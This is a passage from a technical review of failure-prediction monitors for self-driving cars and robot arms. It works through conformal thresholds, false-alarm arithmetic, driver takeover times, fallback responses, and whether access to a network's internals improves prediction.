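The proof assumes that the n old drives and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new drive is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. With 99 old drives and α = 5%, k is 95, so the new drive causes a false alarm only if it ranks among the top 5 of 100. The argument works for any score, however poor, and doesn't require a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

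The guarantee has some important limits:

- It is an average over possible sets of calibration drives. With one particular set of 99, the actual rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 999 drives, the difference is about 0.7 points.
- For α = 5%, the developer needs at least 19 drives. With fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded score is high enough.
- Exchangeability fails if the new drives come from another city or season, or follow a software update that changes how the car drives.
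- It covers only false alarms. A monitor that outputs random numbers would meet it and catch almost no failures.

Single frames are also not exchangeable in this way, because frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from a new drive. The calculation therefore uses one number per drive.

### FAIL-Detect: a threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold works badly if normal scores rise and fall during a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations to do tasks such as folding a towel. FAIL-Detect uses only successful attempts to train the score and set the threshold.

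Their best score comes from a normalizing flow. For an observation O, the network f estimates the corresponding Gaussian noise z in one step, and the score is the squared length of z:

z = O + f(O), score = |z|².

An observation similar to those in the successful attempts should produce typical Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce a larger z. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, the score is the negative log-likelihood of z. The score leaves out the determinant term, which is hard to estimate when each observation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

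To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues split the successful attempts into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ(t) at each moment t and a width w(t), which in most of their tests is larger where normal scores vary more. For each attempt j in the second group, they find its largest deviation above the average, measured in widths:

d_j = max over t of [s_j(t) − μ(t)] / w(t).

(The paper's appendix subtracts in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since an upper limit depends on scores above the average.) The 95% quantile of these deviations is h, and the threshold is

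θ(t) = μ(t) + h·w(t).

Suppose h is 1.5. While the robot grasps an object, the average is 10 and the width 4, so the threshold is 16. While it carries the object, the average is 2 and the width 1, so the threshold is 3.5. If the robot then drops the object and the score rises to 5, the alarm sounds, which it would not have done with a constant threshold of 16.

Each attempt contributes only its largest deviation, so the guarantee applies to whole attempts. At most 5% of successful attempts should trigger any alarm, provided that they are exchangeable with the calibration attempts and that there are enough calibration attempts. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had up to 693 attempts for the second group. On real robots, several thresholds were based on only 12 to 18 attempts, too few for a 5% guarantee. With 12 calibration attempts, a new successful attempt has a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) of exceeding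 the largest deviation among them.

The flow score ranked in the top three of nine scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots. With the best score for each task, the average of the true positive and true negative rates was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best score after the test makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

Xu and colleagues also tested the changing threshold on its own, applying it to an older score that measures how much the robot's successive plans disagree. Alarms came earlier in all eight settings, while a weighted accuracy measure rose in five and fell in three.

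The robot tests also included settings where exchangeability failed. After the researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced a white towel with a green one, thresholds from the original setting often flagged most of the successful attempts. Recalibrating with successful attempts from the new setting helped. A self-driving car that moves to a new city could have the same problem.

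Developers can use the calibration method with any driving score, but the threshold θ(t) requires runs to go through similar phases at similar times. Attempts to fold a towel do this, but 40 seconds into a drive, one car may be on a motorway and another at a junction. A shuttle on a fixed route could use its position instead of time. For other cars, developers could calibrate a separate threshold for each type of road. The flow score is also not black-box in this form, because its observations include image features from the robot's own control network. An outside monitor would need its own image encoder.

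### Why most alarms are false

Even a fixed false positive rate can produce very different shares of false alarms. If a share π of cases ends in failure, Bayes' rule gives

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Kuhn's combined monitor for BMW's test cars recognised about 86% of disengagement sequences seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of about 15%. The table applies these rates to different shares of failures.

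| Share of cases that fail | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 174 |

Kuhn's test set corresponds to the first row. For ten-second sequences, a 1% rate would mean a disengagement about every 17 minutes. As the driving system improves and disengagements become rarer, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms will be correct. With one disengagement per hour, precision would be only 1.6%.

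An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by TPR/FPR, which is 5.7 here. That is useful for choosing recordings for an engineer to review, but hardly enough to justify emergency braking. If 1% of cases fail, the monitor would need a false positive rate below 0.9%, at the same true positive rate, for half its alarms to be correct.

### Thresholds that miss their target

The false positive rate on the road can also differ from the one the developer chose. Cheng and colleagues set EvoEye's thresholds on one set of simulated drives and tested them on another. They don't report the resulting false positive rates, but these follow from the precision P, the recall R and the share of unsafe frames π:

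FPR = π·R·(1 − P) / [P·(1 − π)].

On the highway, 1,242 of 32,546 test frames were unsafe, or 3.8%. EvoEye flagged 48.9% of the unsafe frames, about 607, with a precision of 21.7%. It must have flagged about 2,800 frames in total, of which about 2,190 were safe. That is 7.0% of the 31,304 safe frames, compared with the intended false positive rate of 5%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

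| Monitor | Highway, target 5% | Highway, target 1% | Intersection, target 5% | Intersection, target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 7.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Time-to-collision | – | – | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Part of EvoEye's highway recall therefore comes from a looser threshold than intended. The autoencoder missed its highway targets by a similar amount, which suggests that the drives used to set the thresholds happened to be easier than the test drives. There were only 25 of these drives, so the threshold was much less certain than you would expect from their 10,330 frames.

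Of those 25 drives, 19 ended without a collision, just enough for a conformal threshold at α = 5%. The threshold would be the highest score in any of the 19. It should keep false alarms to one safe drive in 20, compared with EvoEye's 42 in 50, but it would probably also miss many collisions.

### Alarms per minute

In a minute of normal driving, a monitor running at 20 frames per second produces 1,200 scores. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 60 of them are false positives. If these occurred independently from frame to frame, they would form about 57 separate alarms, counting consecutive false positives as one alarm, or nearly one per second.

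In reality, false alarms come in runs, because a scene that looks dangerous in one frame usually still does in the next. The 60 frames form 1.5 alarms per minute if each run lasts two seconds, and about one alarm every three minutes if each lasts ten. The rate per frame is 5% in all these cases.

In EvoEye's highway test, the monitor raised at least one false alarm in each of 42 safe drives. All 75 test drives together lasted 27 minutes, which gives a rough minimum of 1.5 false alarms per minute. The scenarios were designed to contain cut-ins and sudden braking, so ordinary motorway driving should produce fewer.

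### Waiting for confirmation

Averaging the last N scores, as Kuhn does, suppresses brief false alarms but delays correct ones. If the score jumps from a to b, the average passes the threshold θ after more than

N(θ − a)/(b − a)

new scores. For a jump from 0 to 1, this gives the 14 scores of Kuhn's filter, which has N = 30 and θ = 0.45. If a busy junction has already raised the score to 0.3, it takes only 7. If the score jumps from 0 to only 0.6, it takes 23, and a jump to 0.4 never triggers an alarm.

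Another method raises an alarm only after K consecutive scores exceed the threshold. This delays the alarm by at least K − 1 frame intervals, so requiring three scores at 20 frames per second adds at least 0.1 seconds. A single low score restarts the count, which can delay the alarm further.

In 39 of 50 safe highway drives (78%), EvoEye raised false alarms on three frames in a row. If frames were independent, its false-alarm rate of 7% per frame would produce such a run in only about 13% of drives of average length, and waiting for three consecutive alarms would suppress nearly all false alarms. To remove the long runs seen in these drives, the monitor would have to wait much longer, which would shorten the warning before real collisions by the same amount.

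### How much warning a driver needs

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from automated cars. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task needed 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

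Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so a warning time based on the average is too short for them. Response times in real cars can also differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers.

The danger continues after the driver starts to brake. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the assistance disengaged. When the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter of these conflicts lasted more than five seconds. Adding 2.1 seconds to the average takeover time gives nearly five seconds, although the two figures come from different situations.

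Based on the experiments in the review, the recommended warning time is 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) also used it in a simulator with drivers who were doing a memory task. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, so it was about 194 metres from the crash site when the warning came. EvoEye's median lead time was shorter, at 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at intersections. Kuhn's monitor could warn seven seconds ahead, but with far too many false alarms for a distracted driver to trust it.

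Earlier warnings are not always better, because drivers can mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it, according to evidence cited by Liang and colleagues. At a precision of 5.5%, 94.5% of alarms would in fact be false.

### Braking, stopping and remote help

An automatic response avoids the takeover time. The table shows how long a car needs to stop once the brakes reach the given deceleration.

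| Braking | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 8 m/s² | 1.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Gentle, 3 m/s² | 4.6 s | 9.3 s |

EvoEye's typical warning at an intersection would therefore leave enough time for an emergency stop at city speeds, but not for a gentle one. Gentle braking can still help, since 2.8 seconds of it slows a car from 50 km/h to about 20 km/h.

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, while slowing down slightly does little harm. A developer could therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping. Remote help is probably too slow to prevent a collision a few seconds away, because the operator first has to understand the scene through a video link. It is better suited to a car that has already stopped and can't plan a way forward.

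### Argus: a monitor that takes control

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that takes over the driving. Argus checks each planned trajectory against a three-second forecast of the surrounding traffic. It predicts vehicle motion with a simple steering and acceleration model and assumes that pedestrians keep their speed and direction. It gradually enlarges the predicted outlines of vehicles to allow for errors. The forecast follows fixed rules, but a neural network locates the other road users from camera images.

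Argus takes over if at least four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has been stuck for some time. A rule-based driver then steers around obstacles and controls the speed. The original system gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

The researchers tested different alarm rules on ten simulated routes with UniAD, a driving network that plans directly from camera images. A takeover counted as correct if it came in the three seconds before a violation, such as a collision.

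| Hazardous checks needed | Precision | Recall | Routes completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Requiring a fourth hazardous check before a takeover removed false takeovers without losing any correct ones, but requiring a fifth reduced recall by a third. The percentages are consistent with only six violations, so the best rule might be different on other routes.

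In a larger test with three driving networks on 240 routes, precision averaged 64% and recall 94%. It is unclear how the researchers counted successful takeovers, since when a takeover prevents a violation, there is no violation to check it against. The effect on driving is easier to interpret, with Argus preventing 64% of violations on average. On the 220 shorter routes, UniAD's collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre.

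These networks crash so often that the 64% precision is a poor guide to how the same rule would perform on a car fit for public roads, which would face far fewer real hazards. The test also depends on conditions that a real car would not have. Building the view of the surroundings took about 0.36 seconds per check on the researchers' computer, so four checks would take more than a second. The speed formula assumes braking at 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve, so a real car would have to start braking earlier.

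### Connected Dependability Cage: stopping and calling for help

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors with several possible responses. One monitor compares the objects detected by separate camera and laser networks within a zone that grows with the car's speed. It is grey-box because it needs the networks' object lists. The other uses methods such as autoencoders to look for unfamiliar scenes in camera images.

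If the networks' outputs conflict, the design can exclude the unreliable network. If the scene is unfamiliar, it can switch to a simpler, rule-based system that detects objects from their shape in the laser data. It can also stop the car and alert a remote operator, who can change the driving mode, drive the car remotely or send someone to it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they fixed a poster of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the laser network did not recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In another, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The second monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network with a recording of this scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm for it.

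These demonstrations showed individual scenes and did not measure a false alarm rate or test the switch to the rule-based system. Once retraining makes the monitor treat the scene as familiar, the driving system has to stop for the person on the ground without the monitor's help.

### Rules for cars on public roads

Regulators require fallback responses, but the available summaries don't mention learned failure predictors. According to MarkLines' summary, the UN regulation for automated lane keeping requires the car to hand over safely to the driver and to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. A failure predictor could trigger the handover earlier, but a manufacturer can also meet the requirement with fixed rules.

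On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global technical regulation requires a safety management system, testing in simulation and on real roads, and a documented argument that the car is safe. Manufacturers also have to monitor and report on safety after deployment, which means collecting evidence across many vehicles rather than predicting a failure in one of them seconds ahead.

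The learned predictors described here ran in simulators, on recorded drives or in research and test vehicles. None of these studies documents a manufacturer using one in cars it sells or in a commercial robotaxi service. Wang and colleagues mention that Waymo uses backup hardware, but it takes over only after a component has failed.

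## What access to the system's internals adds

A better threshold can't make up for information that a score lacks. White-box monitors take extra information from inside the driving network.

In most published comparisons, monitors that use the system's internals outperform those that use only outside information. But in a September 2026 audit, simple outside information predicted failures at least about as well as internal features in every test.

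### Attention maps

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, turned attention maps into an anomaly score. For a network f that converts a camera image x into a steering angle, the attention map is the derivative

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

A pixel has a high value in the map if a small change to that pixel of the image would noticeably change the steering. These values are derivatives and fluctuate sharply between similar images, so ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to 20 copies of each image and averages their maps.

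In normal driving, the bright areas of the map follow the edges of the lane. In one example, much of the brightness had moved to the background shortly before the car left the road. The researchers tested three ways to reduce a map to one number: its average brightness, the change in brightness since the previous map, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. The best version of ThirdEye takes the highest score in each one-second window and compares it with a threshold, which is set for 5% false alarms using the same Gamma method as SelfOracle.

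Two of these scores are loosely justified. Stocco and colleagues expected the maps to become paler before a failure, yet the monitor raises an alarm when the average is high. The printed formula for the change in brightness adds positive and negative differences, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the road to the background without changing in total.

They tested ThirdEye on the steering network DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, with 349 failures in 71 laps. Unusual weather or lighting caused about a third of the failures, and deliberately faulty networks caused the rest. The main measure was F3, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

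F3 = 10PR / (9P + R).

The version of ThirdEye that measured changes in brightness reached an F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. On faulty networks alone, ThirdEye scored 96% and SelfOracle 69%. Part of the overall gap seems to come from how the researchers averaged the results. Mean precision and recall were 44% and 99% for ThirdEye, and 31% and 86% for SelfOracle. F3 scores calculated from those means would be 88% and 73%.

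In one example, a faulty network misses a right-hand bend and drives straight on. ThirdEye's score, which is computed from attention maps, jumps a few seconds before the car leaves the road. SelfOracle's score rises only afterwards, when the camera view has become unfamiliar.

### Variance over dropout samples and ensembles

Strickland and colleagues used dropout to measure the uncertainty of their collision predictor. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal applied dropout to the driving network itself in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018). They ran each camera image through a steering network 128 times, with different units switched off each time, and used the variance of the steering angles as the uncertainty score.

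They also built a version that assigns a probability to each of 200 steering ranges, 0.25 degrees wide. For this network, one of the scores is the mutual information

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p_t),

where p_t are the probabilities from pass t, p̄ is their average over all T passes, and H is the entropy. In an invented example with two passes, each pass gives 50% to left and 50% to right. The entropy is 0.69 both for the average and for each pass, so I is 0. If one pass instead gives 100% to left and the other 100% to right, the average is the same but each pass has zero entropy, so I is 0.69. Mutual information is therefore high when the passes contradict each other, and low when they agree that two directions are equally good.

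Michelmore and colleagues checked whether uncertainty was higher for visibly wrong steering angles and before crashes, but neither test involved an outside monitor. In preliminary simulator results, mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before crashes. A desktop computer ran the 128 passes fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six images per second. When Kuhn adapted the method to BMW's recordings, it did far worse than the LSTM trained on the car's motion.

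Grewal and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles, which are several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. Both methods use the variance of the steering angles as the score. They tested them on 265 failures from the ThirdEye recordings and chose the threshold that worked best for each method. The times are for a processor without a graphics card.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3, faulty networks | Time per image |
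|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 93% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76% | 90% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 57% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 84% | about 260 ms |

An ensemble of five networks did almost as well as one of 50. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the five-network ensemble and could process no more than four images per second on the test computer.

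Grewal and colleagues found that SelfOracle did better overall than ThirdEye, the reverse of the 2022 result. They adjusted the length of the detection windows to each recording's frame rate and set SelfOracle's threshold for 1% false alarms instead of 5%. ThirdEye still did much better on faulty networks, so the ranking depends on both the kind of failure and the details of the test.

The ensembles' success is weaker evidence for the value of internal access than it seems. Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 and apparently ran them on existing recordings of the original network or a faulty version driving the car. If so, the ensemble never used the internals of the network that failed. It supplied several additional predictions from the camera images, much as *Arguing Machines* supplied one. An outsider with similar training images could build the same monitor.

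### Probes on planner features

A probe is a small network that learns to predict failures from the internal numbers of a larger network, which stays unchanged. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* introduces a probe called RiskMonitor and tests it on four end-to-end planners.

Shortly before they output trajectories, these planners represent the car's plan and each nearby road user as a token, which is a list of 256 or 512 numbers. The first version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these tokens. It combines the plan's token with those of the other road users, giving more weight to the most relevant ones, and outputs the probability that the planned path will come within a metre of a road user in the next three seconds. The second version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the distances between the planned path and the planner's forecasts for other road users.

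The main baseline checks whether the planned path comes within a metre of those forecasts. It is grey-box because it needs the forecasts, but it doesn't use the tokens. The table gives results on the public data set nuScenes, where 7 to 8% of the plans were labelled as collisions.

| Planner | AUROC: rule | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: tokens and distances | Average precision: rule | Average precision: tokens | Average precision: tokens and distances |
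|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.618 |
| VAD | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.907 | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.510 |
| GenAD | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.546 |

The tokens had a significantly higher AUROC than the rule on three planners, but no significant advantage in average precision on any of them. The rule is precise when it predicts a collision, but it gives every other plan a score of zero, and those plans included 39 to 55% of the collisions. Adding the distances to the tokens significantly improved both measures on all four planners.

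This makes RiskMonitor-G the best monitor in the comparison, but it doesn't show that the tokens are necessary. Every learned monitor in the study uses them, and a network trained only on the distances might do just as well.

Variance was a poor predictor of collisions in traffic. For UniAD, dropout reached an AUROC of 0.640, and the variance of the planned end point across five retrained planners reached 0.599. A planner's output can vary a lot on an empty road and hardly at all on a path that another car is about to cross. The good results in the Udacity simulator came from lane keeping without other traffic, so they are weak evidence that variance can predict collisions in traffic.

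The tokens may contain information about objects missing from the planner's output. In 11 to 21% of the collisions, the planner had not detected the object the car hit. RiskMonitor-T still ranked most of these cases above normal driving (AUROC 0.82 to 0.89). At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught only 13 to 52% of them, compared with 57 to 66% of the collisions with detected objects. The ranking could also reflect the surroundings rather than traces of the missed object, since collisions may be more common on crowded streets.

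In simulated emergencies, the researchers made the car brake to a standstill whenever a monitor raised an alarm. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 33.3% with the rule. The rule did worst in frontal scenarios, where the collision rate was 81.6%, compared with 43.6% for RiskMonitor-T. Every scenario contained a hazard, so the test didn't penalise unnecessary braking. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, with one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G warned of only 34 to 54% of the collision episodes.

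Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, combined a novelty score with a failure probe. Both use the scene encoding, the internal summary from which a planner generates its trajectories. The novelty score is the NLL of this encoding under a flow that gradually transforms it into a Gaussian mixture:

NLL(z₁) = −ln p₀(z₀) + ∫ ∇·u dt.

Here z₁ is the encoding, z₀ is the corresponding point in the mixture, p₀ is the mixture's density, and u is the velocity of the transformation. The integral serves the same purpose as the determinant in an ordinary normalizing flow.

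The probe predicts collisions and departures from the drivable area. The researchers had no real violation labels to train it on, so they used distances instead. They covered the car's outline with circles of radius R. The collision penalty is exp(R − d) − 1 when the distance d from a circle's centre to an obstacle is less than R, and zero otherwise. REDOUBT combines the novelty score, the probe's output and a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories.

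In simulations with reactive traffic, REDOUBT had an AUROC of 0.757 for collisions and 0.795 for leaving the drivable area, averaged over four planners. The planners' confidence alone reached 0.657 and 0.671. Wang and colleagues compared REDOUBT only with other scores from the same planners, so the results can't show an advantage over an outside monitor.

Their headline recall of 90.5% also counts every rare type of scene as unsafe, even if the car drives through it without a violation, so it is not a failure detection rate. Rare scenes without a violation contributed 10.7 percentage points, familiar scenes with a violation contributed 1.2, and rare scenes with a violation contributed the rest. The researchers give no false positive rate for this combined test.

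### The 2026 audit

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether internal features help a monitor that already has good outside information. They trained one classifier on the outside information alone and another of the same kind on both, then compared the two on the same samples.

Separate accuracy figures for monitors with and without access to the system's internals don't show how much that access adds. Suppose one monitor catches 75 of 100 failures and another catches 70 of the same 100. Together they could catch anywhere from 75 to 100, depending on how many failures both catch. The weaker monitor could therefore add as many as 25 failures to the stronger one's total, or none.

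The first system in the audit was VAD, one of the planners in the RiskMonitor study. It plans six positions over the next three seconds. The outside information consisted of 24 numbers: nine for the car's own state, three for the driving command and 12 for the planned positions. The internal features were 512 numbers from VAD's planning stage. The table gives the AUROC for several definitions of failure, based on nuScenes recordings of human driving.

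| Failure | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
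| Planned path comes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding the internal features brought no statistically clear improvement for any of the five failures with a combined test. Scores were slightly lower, but the features may still contain useful information, because a classifier with 536 inputs instead of 24 has more opportunities to learn chance patterns.

The first four definitions favour the outside monitor because they depend on the planned path, which it receives as input. They also count harmless differences as failures. The six planned positions are on average 1.75 seconds ahead, so a plan that follows the human's path exactly but about 4 km/h slower has an average error of 2 metres. A monitor could predict many such errors from the car's speed.

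Contact with the road boundary and closeness to road users are stricter tests because their labels depend on the map and on other road users' actual future positions, which the outside monitor doesn't receive. The outside monitor still predicted boundary contact better than the internal features did. For closeness to road users, both monitors scored about 0.70, which is only modestly useful. Advani and colleagues don't report a combined monitor for this failure, although of the six failures, this one is the most similar to a collision with traffic.

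The second system, LaneSegNet, draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. Failure means the predicted lane lines are on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The output monitor uses 167 measurements of the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence. In a complete car this monitor would be grey-box, because LaneSegNet would send the lane map to other modules.

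| Input | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, all cameras | NLL | 0.636 |
| Image features, road area only | NLL | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | NLL | 0.729 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Trained classifier | 0.773 |
| Image and bird's-eye-view features | Trained classifier | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Trained classifier | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of features | Trained classifier | 0.811 |

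The change from adding the features was −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Over five training runs, the average change was 0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely with this kind of classifier. Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs also made little difference. When the monitor rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, the failure rate among the rest fell from 23.5% to 22.9%.

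The audit also tested whether the NLL of VAD's internal features could predict failures, defined as a large path error or a collision. The AUROC was 0.500 for image features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features, so the scores were little or no better than chance. The NLL probably worked better for LaneSegNet because an unusual image can directly cause a mapping error. VAD's failures are mostly disagreements with a human driver, which also occur in ordinary scenes.

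### How far the audit's results apply

The audit covers only two networks, and VAD never controlled the car. In real driving, a planner replaces its plan many times before the three seconds are over, so it might correct a path that touches the road boundary. Small errors could also build up and take the car into situations that the recordings don't contain.

The audit's probes were deliberately small, and RiskMonitor-T's results suggest that a better one might extract more from the same network. RiskMonitor-T reached an AUROC of 0.851 for VAD plans that came within a metre of a road user. The audit's probe for a similar failure reached 0.705, and a version that used the tokens of 32 road users reached 0.697. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies define closeness differently and RiskMonitor's label applies to 7.7% of plans, compared with 12.8% in the audit. But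 the gap is large enough to leave open whether internal features would improve prediction of this failure.

Some of the high scores also reflect the difference between turning and driving straight. The driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths alone, all the monitors performed close to chance. For example, if 20% of frames were turns, and half of those failed while only 5% of straight frames did, a monitor that only detected turns would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it couldn't predict which turns would fail.

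### Why earlier studies favoured white-box monitors

The audit doesn't contradict the results of ThirdEye or of Grewal and colleagues, because those studies compared internal monitors with a much weaker outside baseline. That baseline, SelfOracle, scores how novel an image is. It doesn't use the car's speed or planned path, and it doesn't learn from failures. The internal monitors beat it, but the studies didn't test them against the best monitor an outsider could build.

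Whether internal features appear better than outside information can depend on which outside information is used. For VAD's path errors and collisions, the internal features reached an AUROC of 0.844. The car's state and driving command together reached 0.753, and the planned path and command reached 0.815, so a study with only one of these baselines would have found the internal features better. However, the car's state, planned path and command together reached 0.900.

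The classifiers in the audit also had to learn from examples of failures, while ThirdEye and the ensembles needed only data from normal driving. An ensemble may still be the best choice for lane keeping if a developer has no examples of failures.

No study has yet tested how much access to the planner's internals improves collision prediction while the planner is driving in traffic. In such a test, the outside monitor should first receive the car's motion, the planned path and obstacles detected by its own sensors. This would be a strong baseline, since EvoEye did nearly as well with obstacle data alone as with all of Apollo's messages. The researchers would then add the planner's tokens and measure how many more collisions the monitor predicts at the same false alarm rate. The test should also include deliberately faulty networks, since neither the audit nor the RiskMonitor study included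 any.

### Other reasons to choose one or the other

Accuracy is only one consideration. The table summarises the others.

| | Black-box monitor | White-box monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Different vendor | Can use the same inputs, but may need new training data | Needs new code and new training data |
| Software update | Keeps running, but its accuracy may change | Usually needs retraining if the network changes |
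| Secrecy | Works without the network, though a planned path helps | Needs access to the network |
| Computing cost | Usually one small network or a formula | From one small network to many runs of the driving network |
| Faults inside the model | Detectable only through their effects | Sometimes detectable earlier |
| Finding the cause | Shows when driving became risky | Can show which part of the image affected the output |
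| Independence | Can have its own sensors and software | Shares the driving system's errors |

Unlike speed and acceleration, internal features don't mean the same thing in every car. Connecting RiskMonitor to four planners required finding the right tokens in each planner's code, working out how that planner expressed positions and times, and training a separate monitor for it. An update that retrains the network can change what a given position in a token represents. An outside classifier would still receive meaningful inputs after such an update, though it would need new tests too.

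Secrecy matters most to people outside the manufacturer, such as car owners and independent testers, who normally can't obtain the planned path. In the audit, the outside monitor's AUROC for VAD's path errors and collisions fell from 0.900 to 0.753 without the planned path. A manufacturer could recover much of this loss by exporting the planned path, without revealing the network.

Using a system's internals doesn't always take more computing time. A probe such as RiskMonitor adds only a small network, because the planner has already computed the tokens it reads. In tests by Grewal and colleagues, five copies of DAVE-2 ran in parallel on one processor and were faster than SelfOracle. But each copy is only about 4.7 megabytes, and an ensemble of five would take far more computing power with a large planner such as UniAD, because the car would have to run several versions of the planner's main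 components.

The best argument for internal access is that it may reveal faults in the driving network before they affect the car's path. ThirdEye's example of the missed bend and its lead over SelfOracle on faulty networks in both studies support this. An outside monitor with a map might also notice that the planned path goes straight where the road bends. No study has compared internal access with such a monitor on these faults, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

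Attention maps can also help engineers find the cause of a failure, for example by showing that the steering depended on the background instead of the lane markings. They show which pixels affect the output, but not why the network learned to use them. Engineers can examine the network's internals after the drive, using recordings selected by a black-box monitor, when ThirdEye's 260 milliseconds per image hardly matter.

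A separate monitor can be more independent of the planner than a probe inside it. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) point out that learned planners are difficult to verify under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and propose a separate supervisor. A probe inside the planner can miss the same things the planner misses. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, and RiskMonitor-T also missed the coming collision. A monitor with its own camera and detection network might have detected the bus. But a black-box monitor isn't automatically independent. The one in the audit had no sensors of its own, so if VAD had overlooked a bus, the monitor would have had no information about it either.
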